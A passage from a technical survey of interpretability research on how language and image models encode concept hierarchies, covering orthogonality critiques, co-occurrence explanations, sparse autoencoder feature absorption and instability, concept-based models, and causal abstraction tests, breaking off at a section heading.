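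A model with only six tokens, a to f, shows how this can happen. Suppose whitening has made the six token vectors orthogonal to one another, each with length one. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The concept vectors are averages of their tokens:

- blegg = (a + b + c)/3
- rube = (d + e + f)/3
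- lant = a
- nant = b

The predicted right angles all appear:

- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = (1/3 − 0) − (1/3 − 0) = 0

The critics' version uses sums instead of averages, which makes the first product −2. But the paper's rule for lengths gives averages here, so the critics' point holds. The words mean nothing, and any other way of sorting the six tokens into a hierarchy would work equally well.

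Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of n small terms, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. Its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and a dot product of that size means the angle between the vectors is about a degree away from 90.

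The polytopes are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. This almost never happens in 2,048 dimensions, so almost any handful of categories will form a polytope, whether or not they are related.

### Whether the final paper answers it

In a reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones, which are also in the final 2025 version.

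One control replaces each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosines are then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the right angles do not come merely from the number of dimensions. This control is weaker than it looks, because geometry alone can move the cosine away from 0. If a concept and its random parent are orthogonal and equally long, the concept minus the parent points partly away from the parent, at a cosine of −0.71. The control shows that the test can fail, but the bleggs would pass it too, since their true parent also fits better than a random one.

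A better control shuffles the token vectors, so that "mammal" might contain the vectors for dog, sandwich and running, and "animal" those three plus France, scientist and diamond. The shuffled concepts were just as orthogonal as the real ones, which confirms a large part of the objection. An appendix to the final paper explains that the right angle arises because the parent contains all the child's words, as with the bleggs.

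Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that a child's sample no longer fell entirely within its parent's. The cosines for the real concepts stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled ones dropped to around −0.2, about nine times the typical size for two random vectors. This is probably because a shuffled parent and child have nothing in common except the words that appear in both samples, so their vectors become less similar when the samples overlap less. Real animal words share a direction, so a different sample of them gives nearly the same vector.

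This answers the claim that the result is entirely an artefact, by showing that words cluster together in real categories but not in random ones. But it doesn't quite show that the model arranges categories in a hierarchy, because none of these controls tests a parent that merges two real but unrelated categories. Suppose mammal words cluster around (1, 0) and furniture words around (0, 1). The made-up concept "mammal or piece of furniture" averages to (½, ½), and subtracting it from "mammal" leaves (½, −½). These two vectors are orthogonal, and would stay nearly orthogonal with a different sample of words because each cluster is tight, so a nonsensical parent can pass the orthogonality test.

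The two cases differ in whether siblings resemble each other. In the example, mammals and furniture have a cosine of 0, whereas mammals and birds should have a high cosine because both contain the "animal" vector. The final paper also measures this. In Gemma, the cosine between two concepts broadly follows their distance in WordNet, and after shuffling, siblings become almost orthogonal. This seems better evidence of a hierarchy than the right angles are.

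The exchange about opposites was less conclusive. The critics expected joy words to have negative values along the "sadness" direction, but found them spread around zero. Park replied that the critics' plot had not included a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so sadness is not orthogonal to sadness − joy. The positive cosine between sadness and joy is not necessarily a problem for the theory, since both are emotions and should share that component. Park also said that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a length, and that polytopes follow naturally from this. The theory also predicts that words gather at the polytopes' corners, but in practice they do so only loosely.

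### An explanation from which words appear together

If the hierarchy in Gemma's token vectors is real, its origin still needs explaining. Park and colleagues derive it from the principle that a concept vector should change one concept and leave finer ones alone. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that related words tend to appear near each other in text.

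They measure this with a score for each pair of words i and j:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The score is zero for unrelated words and rises as they appear together more often. Nava and Wyart found that the average score falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. For example, "tree" and "plant" appear together more than "tree" and "organism".

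Their theory assumes that the score depends only on this distance and derives the consequences for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. The leading eigenvectors of the table of scores determine these vectors to a good approximation. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue shows how much of the pattern in the table that eigenvector captures.

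Take a tree of seven words, in which "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". For these words, Nava and Wyart fitted the curve 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the distance in the tree. Working out the eigenvectors from that curve gives the following:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
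| 2 | 2.7 | Plants from animals |
| 3 and 4 | 1.8 each | Flowers from trees, and birds from fish |

The broad division comes first and the finer ones follow because of the tree's symmetry. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either ignores that division or gives its two sides opposite signs. The same is true of every other division. Nava and Wyart prove that, as long as the score falls with distance, the leading eigenvalue for a division higher in the tree is at least as large as that for any division lower down. The last two eigenvalues in the table are equal, so real data may mix those two divisions.

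The test used trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The match in Gemma was similar with and without whitening, so the criticism of whitening doesn't apply to this result.

Nava and Wyart repeated the orthogonality test on artificial vectors built only from a fitted curve. The cosines between parents and the steps down to their children were again close to 0, even with separate 70 per cent samples, but not exactly 0, although these vectors contain no noise. The curve is a function of WordNet distance, so the tree was built into these vectors. The experiment shows that right angles appear whenever similarity falls with distance in a tree. The evidence that real text behaves this way comes from the word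 counts.

The theory applies to word2vec, not to how a transformer learns, and it describes averages but not the variation around them. The tests also leave out words that have more than one of the meanings studied, for which a language model's use of context would matter most.

### What geometry can say about mechanism

Word2vec has one vector per word and no layers that could carry out an inference such as "a schnauzer is a dog, dogs are animals, so a schnauzer is an animal". If its vectors have the same geometry as Gemma's, that geometry can't be evidence that Gemma reasons this way.

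Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but does not exist because it is useful. Their results show only that word statistics are enough to produce the arrangement. A transformer could acquire it from those statistics and then come to rely on it, and only interventions can show whether it does.

If a concept's position depends on the words that appear near its name, the position will be right when things of the same kind appear in the same texts, and may be wrong when they don't. Whales are mammals but mostly appear in text about the sea, so a model may misplace them. Similarly, in image classifiers, the template for a reef fish was close to the one for a coral reef. A model can do well on a test that averages over hundreds of WordNet concepts even if it misplaces cases like these.

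### Names of several words, and the layers in between

The token vectors leave out most of what a language model has learned. They represent only single tokens, so "Babe Ruth" has no vector of its own, and they don't describe the model's intermediate layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) introduces Linear Hierarchical Encoding, a method that covers both multi-token names and intermediate layers.

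The method uses prompts such as "Osaka is part of", to which the model should answer "Japan". It takes the model's representation s of the child, Osaka, at one layer, and its representation o of the parent, Japan, at another. It then approximates the model's computation between the two with a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

The method gets W by measuring how small changes in s affect o and averaging the results over many examples. It then runs the map backwards to turn a parent's representation into a direction among the children's representations. To place a new child, it picks the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's representation. Each level of the hierarchy has a separate map in each domain, so the step from cities to countries uses a different map from the step from countries to regions.

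Sakata and colleagues tested this on locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so that they were studying how the model represents what it knows. They also tested the map on parts of the hierarchy left out of its training. For locations, they trained it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. This is harder than holding out some of the words for "animal", because the parents are new as well as the children.

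The table gives the share of children that each method assigned to the right parent in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of the hierarchy. "Averaging" uses the mean representation of a parent's children as the parent's direction. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which can't assign children to a parent missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues included some of the test data in its training.

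| Domain | Averaging | Linear classifier | Linear Hierarchical Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Research topics | 29% | 36% | 52% |
| People | 47% | 63% | 89% |
| Organisations | 35% | 72% | 93% |
| Organisms | 44% | 55% | 72% |

The new method did best in every domain, even against a classifier with an unfair advantage. This is the best evidence so far that a simple rule for reading "is a kind of" from a model's layers can extend to unfamiliar parts of a hierarchy. However, some domains are harder than others, because only locations and research topics have a fourth level, where there are many more parents to choose from. The relations also differ between domains, since Osaka is part of Japan rather than a kind of Japan. Sakata and colleagues chose settings for each model that gave high scores, which may have slightly inflated the results.

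Some of the mistakes suggest that the method recovers separate links rather than a whole hierarchy. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and also in Eastern Asia, which does not include India. It correctly identified dolphins as cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but chose fish at the next level up. The method does not require its answers at different levels to be consistent.

A map trained on one domain also often picked the right parents in another, but adding its directions to change the model's answers worked much less well there than in its own domain. The relation can therefore remain readable in a new domain even when the same directions have much less effect on what the model does.

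Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They used a technique that summarises the clusters and loops in a cloud of points. The average distance between pairs of hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between these domains and ordinary nouns from reviews and other texts. But the points for the hierarchical domains had been transformed by the learned maps, while those for the ordinary nouns came straight from the model, so some of the difference may come from the maps. Running groups of unrelated nouns through the same procedure would be a fairer comparison.

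### Concepts as bundles of attributes

The approaches described so far define "bird" by its members. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) also defines it by attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs. One concept is a kind of another if it has all the other's attributes, so the hierarchy follows from the attributes. An eagle, for example, has all the attributes of a bird and some more, such as hunting.

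In the model, each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ that divide the space in two, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives their overlap, and there is a smallest concept that covers both. These properties make the ordering of concepts a lattice.

Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always give a lattice, but any table of which objects have which attributes gives one, even if it is filled in at random. The theorem is therefore no more evidence about language models than the polytopes were. That evidence has to come from how well the lattice matches a real hierarchy.

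To measure this, Xiong gives each concept A a profile π, a list of how strongly its vectors point in each attribute's direction, and scales every profile to length one. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over the attributes m. The function σ converts A's value for an attribute into a number between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. The score is high when A has the attributes that matter for B, and it can differ in the two directions, which a cosine can't.

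Suppose "bird" has equal values for feathers and eggs and zero for hunting, while "eagle" has equal values for all three. The score is 0.64 for "an eagle is a bird" and 0.61 for "a bird is an eagle". The correct statement scores higher, but only by 0.03. The scaling keeps every score between 0.27 and 0.73, so the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen to separate yes from no.

Xiong tested the idea on five WordNet domains (animals, plants, food, events and cognition), trying to recover WordNet's "is a" relations, and reports evidence that language models' representations encode such lattices. WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate them and label which objects had them. A model's representations may therefore match GPT-4o's attributes partly because both models learned from much the same text, including the same misconceptions. Nava and Wyart's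 explanation could also apply here, since words for things with shared attributes tend to appear in similar texts. A stricter test would use attributes that people had checked, fit the attribute directions on some domains, and use those directions to recover the hierarchy in another.

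## Relations among features in sparse autoencoders and concept-based models

The geometric methods start from concepts that people have listed, usually in WordNet. A sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary without such a list, so it could reveal relations that nobody thought to look for. But the usual training method tends to break up the hierarchies an analyst would want to find, and a second training run gives a partly different dictionary.

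### How the training works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns a representation x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero. A decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the vector of one feature, so apart from the constant b_d, x̂ is a weighted sum of the vectors of the active features. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to lower this loss:

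L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input, a rule called TopK. Either way, training favours using few features per input, and the loss has no term for how the features relate.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a general feature often breaks into specific ones (feature splitting). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary then has no entry for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept. A similar effect can merge concepts that vary independently, so that a dictionary has an entry for "red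 triangle" instead of separate entries for "red" and "triangle".

An analyst can often spot a split feature and recombine its pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a worse problem, which they call feature absorption. A general feature looks sensible but fails to activate on certain inputs where it should, because a more specific feature activates instead.

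Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" by the vector s and the rest of what it knows about the word "short" by the vector h. The two vectors are orthogonal and have length one. The representation of "short" is s + h, and we can pretend that the representation of any other word starting with S is just s. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these words perfectly:

| | Plain dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
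|---|---|---|
| Vector of the "starts with S" feature | s | s |
| Vector of the "short" feature | h | s + h |
| Activations on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" (λ = 1) | 2 | 1 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the encoder direction for "starts with S" is s − h. Its dot product with s + h is 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature switches off only for "short". Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data in which a general concept occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. At these frequencies, the average penalty is 0.30 for the plain dictionary and 0.25 for the absorbing one, and the autoencoder learned the absorbing one. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered both exactly.

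The proof that absorption lowers the loss allows the vector s + h to have a length greater than one. In the many autoencoders that fix every feature vector's length at one, the "short" feature would need an activation of √2 instead of 1. The average penalty would then be about 0.27, still below 0.30.

The names in this example come from a real case in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's vector pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but the feature's activation was about five times as strong, which compensated for this. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's vector, ablating what remained had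 almost no effect.

Absorption makes it harder to infer a hierarchy from which features are active together. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, yet the features for "short" and for "starts with S" are never active together, so they look like alternatives. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a pattern that absorption leaves in the weights, in which the general feature's encoder subtracts the specific concept and the specific feature's vector contains the general one. But in another of their experiments, a weaker form of this pattern appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The pattern can therefore come from a strong correlation as well as from a true hierarchy.

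Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds released by Google. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They count a case only when a probe correctly identifies a word's first letter, all the main features for that letter are inactive, and a single other feature clearly takes their place, so they probably underestimate how common absorption is. Their measure covers only spelling. The evidence for absorption between kinds of thing is more anecdotal. For example, in a small story-writing model, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger autoencoder had a feature for that name.

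### Dictionaries built to hold a hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones, and adds up their reconstruction errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m features. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If the general feature is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is ‖s + h‖² = 2. If the feature is active, the error is 1. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, which can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

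The Matryoshka autoencoder tested on Gemma 2 2B had five nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 features. With about 40 features active per token, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. It also needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the model's activations instead of 72 per cent, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

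This is a large improvement on the one relation the test covers. But a Matryoshka dictionary only sorts features into groups, with broad and frequent ones first. It doesn't record which early feature a later one belongs under, such as "comma" under "punctuation", so the analyst still has to work out the links.

Under the usual rule, one feature is the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule also links features that have no meaningful relation. In one dictionary, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Another feature had no discernible meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many others.

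Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child feature is active, and require both the parent's vector and the child's to point in the probe's direction. Their autoencoder, Tree SAE, also assigns a parent to each feature below the top level, and the feature can be active only when its parent is. This rules out absorption within an assigned pair, since the child is inactive whenever its parent is.

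On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE and Matryoshka autoencoders had similar absorption rates, both lower than that of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A hierarchical design does not guarantee less absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, a procedure that picks features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left unexplained. This autoencoder reconstructed activations better than any other design that Cao and colleagues compared, but it had more absorption than the TopK autoencoder.

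Tree SAE also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that met both conditions. Its training enforces one of these conditions and encourages the other, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison also used no outside standard such as WordNet. Some of the assigned pairs still did not meet both conditions, and many features were never active.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do use WordNet, and they study the opposite failure, in which the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. They also call this absorption, which is confusing. In their model, each specific concept is a shared family vector plus its own part of length α. If k members of a family are present at once, separate features for them cost λk and leave no error. A single family feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The family feature is therefore cheaper when

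λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.28 for ten. When only one member is present, as with the word "short", the family feature alone never gives a lower loss, because a specific feature also adds λ to the loss and leaves no error. The same preference for few features can therefore hide either the family feature or the specific features, depending on how many members of the family tend to occur together.

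Zhang and colleagues then checked whether real dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small language model, follow the ordering of families that the theory predicts. They chose their statistics on one set of WordNet families and tested them unchanged on new ones. The correlations on the new families were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, in the predicted direction, and families with randomly swapped members did not reproduce them. This control is stronger than most in the work on geometry. But the two layers needed different statistics, and the one that worked at layer 6 did no better than chance at layer 11. Adding a family's direction to the model's activations made the name of the category more likely, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect, so the intervention doesn't show that the model distinguishes the category from its members.

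### Features that change from run to run

All of this assumes that a dictionary's features are a property of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this assumption by training two autoencoders on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features across the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

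Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds and found that only 42 per cent of the features were shared, or 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so a sensible description does not show that a feature will reappear with another seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

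Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. In the table, "stable" features are those that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and "unstable" features are those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

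| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, as in the loss above | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK, trained at several values of k | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Switching off a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

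The unstable features as a group occupied much the same region of the space in every run, although the individual vectors differed, so they were not random either. Similarly, two dictionaries could cover the same flat map, one with north and east as its directions and the other with north-east and north-west. The second dictionary would have no counterpart to "north".

The features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched the larger run, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues also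 prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge as the data grows if there is a single best set of features and training finds it. The results with different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

The kind of text can matter as much as the amount. For example, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that a refusal feature did not carry over from chat to web text. Relations may also fail to carry over. Lee and colleagues warn that if gender and profession were strongly correlated in an autoencoder's training text, an edit based on a feature that links them may fail on text without that correlation.

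### What a relation between unstable features means

If "A is the parent of B" holds in one dictionary but another has no feature like B, the statement may describe only the first dictionary and not the model. This problem is worse for relations than for single features, because both features must be stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, 52 per cent of features were stable, so two features picked at random would both be stable only about 27 per cent of the time. General features at the top of a hierarchy may be stable more often than this suggests, since broad meanings were more common among stable features, while specific features at the bottom are probably stable less often.

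One check is to train several dictionaries and report how often a relation reappears across them, as Gerasimov and colleagues do for single features. This check would also matter for hierarchical designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early features general but does not ensure that the same features return in another run or at another sparsity level. Where individual features don't return, the relation might still hold between the regions they span.

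A relation among features must reappear across training runs, but this is not enough to show that the relation exists in the model, because repeated runs can rule out accidents of training but not biases in the training objective. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a hundred runs could all have a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short".

### When people fix the concepts in advance

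*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) shows that this kind of instability also affects image models whose concepts come from human labels, not only methods that discover their own concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as "grey wings", and then names the species from those predictions alone. Raman and colleagues tested a variant called a concept embedding model, which gives each concept its own vector. They also tested concept directions from the stripes recipe.

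To compare two sets of concept vectors, they list the t nearest neighbours of each concept in both sets, usually with t = 3, and measure the overlap. An overlap of 1 means that every concept has the same neighbours in both. From this they build four scores:

- Stability is the overlap between training runs with different seeds.
- Robustness is the overlap after small changes to the data.
- Responsiveness measures how far the neighbours change when noise replaces the data.
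- Faithfulness compares each concept's neighbours with the concepts that have a similar effect on the model's answers.

As a reference, they also made vectors directly from the human labels, so that concepts which often occur together are close.

On a dataset of bird photos with 112 labelled attributes, both kinds of learned vector scored well below the reference on stability, robustness and faithfulness. The concepts had the same names in every run but their neighbours changed, so choosing the concepts in advance does not determine how they relate to each other.

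An easier test used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "digit 2" should be the colour of the 2s. The stripes recipe matched every concept correctly, but the concept embedding model matched only 87 per cent. Raman and colleagues count this as a failure to capture a known relation, though that relation may hold only in the training data. If the 2s in training are red, a model that treats "2" and "red" as nearly the same concept will go wrong on a blue 2, so a high score on this test could predict worse performance on new data.

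The same question applies to Raman and colleagues' method for correcting errors. In a bottleneck model, an expert can correct some of the predicted concepts before the model gives its answer. The method then gives each remaining concept the average value of its nearest corrected neighbours. If the expert confirms the colour of a bird's wings and body, for example, the method can infer the colour of its tail.

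The method improved accuracy on bird photos when it took neighbours from the human labels and the expert had supplied between 20 and 80 per cent of the concepts, but it reduced accuracy by up to 10 per cent when it took neighbours from the models' own vectors. Good relations can therefore help, but the ones that helped came from counting labels, not from the model. They are also only correlations, so the method would give a grey-winged bird a grey tail even in a region where the local species has a white one.

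### Links between layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) measures the relation "is computed from" in image classifiers, without using concept labels. The work described so far in this section does not cover this relation. VCC takes about 50 photos of one class, divides each into patches whose parts the network represents similarly, and groups the patches at each layer into clusters, each of which counts as a concept.

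To link an earlier concept to a later one, they find the earlier concept's direction v with the stripes recipe. They then take each patch x in the later concept's cluster and ask whether a small step along v at the earlier layer would bring the patch's later representation closer to the centre q of that cluster:

S(x) = −∇‖F(x) − q‖ · v

Here F(x) is the patch's representation at the later layer, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the patch's activations at the earlier layer. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text describes movement towards q. The strength of the link is the share of patches for which S(x) is positive. If 40 out of 50 patches move towards q, the strength is 0.8.

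This share measures how consistent an effect is but not how large. A concept that has a tiny effect on every patch gets a link of 1, while one that has a large effect on half of them gets 0.5. The gradient also describes only very small changes, so the link only predicts what an intervention would do. Kowal and colleagues checked the links indirectly, by showing that patches from concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to give that class a higher score.

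Some of the maps are easy to follow. In a network that recognises tow trucks, "wheel" and "asphalt" at one layer feed into "wheel on the road" at the next. Across the models tested, the last layers usually had about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for its background. An inspector might reasonably expect such a model to struggle to recognise a tow truck on a beach, but Kowal and colleagues did not test such predictions.

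Kowal and colleagues did use the maps to examine, after the fact, why a classifier had labelled a photo of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The classifier represented the wheels and handlebars much as it does for other tricycles, but from the second of the four layers they examined, its representations of the folding hood and the background were closer to its rickshaw concepts. They suggest that this may have caused the error. One could test this by removing the hood concept from the activations and checking whether the answer changes to "tricycle".

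## Testing by intervention whether a model uses a relation

Removing the hood concept from the tricycle photo would show whether that concept affects the classifier's answer, but not how the classifier uses it. Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. Researchers write down a simple model of how the network might reach its answer, make matching changes to the model and the network, and check whether their answers still agree.

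### Swapping one variable between two inputs

The simple model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used such models to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was an instruction to say yes only if an item's price was between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by the price. One simple model for this task has a true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.

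To test this model, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. The analyst copies the part of the representation that supposedly holds one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. This is an interchange intervention. Here is an invented case:

| Run | Range | Price | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
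| Base | 4.00 to 8.00 | 3.00 | No | Yes | No |
| Source | 5.00 to 9.00 | 9.50 | Yes | No | No |
| Base, with "above lower bound" from the source | 4.00 to 8.00 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The correct answer to each prompt is no, but the simple model answers yes after the swap. If Alpaca also switches to yes, the copied activations can't contain only the source's answer.

Other simple models make different predictions for the same pair. Alpaca might compute the midpoint of the range and check whether the price is within half the range's width of it. If so, copying the source's midpoint of 7.00 would leave the answer at no, because the price of 3.00 is 4.00 from that midpoint and only 2.00 is allowed. If Alpaca instead stored the whole range as one variable, copying that variable would also leave the answer at no, because 3.00 is not between 5.00 and 9.00.

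Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of N swaps after which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's answer after swap i = simple model's answer after swap i]

The general requirement, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. A perfect IIA for every variable means that the requirement holds for every swap. But several simple models can meet the requirement for the same network, so a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem.

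### Finding where a variable is stored

The analyst still has to know which part of the representation to copy. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious way to do this is to check each pair for a match, then compare the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found the steps after rotating a layer's space so that each new axis combined many neurons.

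Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns this rotation. It replaces only the part of the base representation that lies in a chosen subspace:

r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and QᵀQ r is the part of r that lies in the subspace they span. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the variable lies along the diagonal. If the base representation is (1, 3) and the source representation is (4, 2), their diagonal parts are (2, 2) and (3, 3). Replacing the base's diagonal part with the source's gives (1, 3) − (2, 2) + (3, 3) = (2, 4), so neither neuron takes its value from the source.

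For each pair of training inputs, DAS works out the simple model's answer after the swap and adjusts Q to make the network more likely to give that answer. The network's weights stay fixed. Each variable gets its own subspace, and another subspace holds activity irrelevant to the answer (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. In Alpaca, successful searches needed 5 to 10 per cent of the representation for each variable.

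Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the price questions correctly. The table gives the highest IIA across the layers and words tested, along with an approximate baseline from random rotations.

| Simple model | IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower bound first | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Checks both bounds separately | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Computes the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Stores the whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

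These results support the two models that check bounds. The two are compatible, since the first leaves the upper-bound check inside the final step. The results are direct evidence about the relation "is computed from", because changing the outcome of a comparison changed the answer in the predicted way.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues point out that their search could miss a variable the network stores in a highly non-linear way, and that researchers can test only the simple models they think of.

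### Whether "is a kind of" decides the answer

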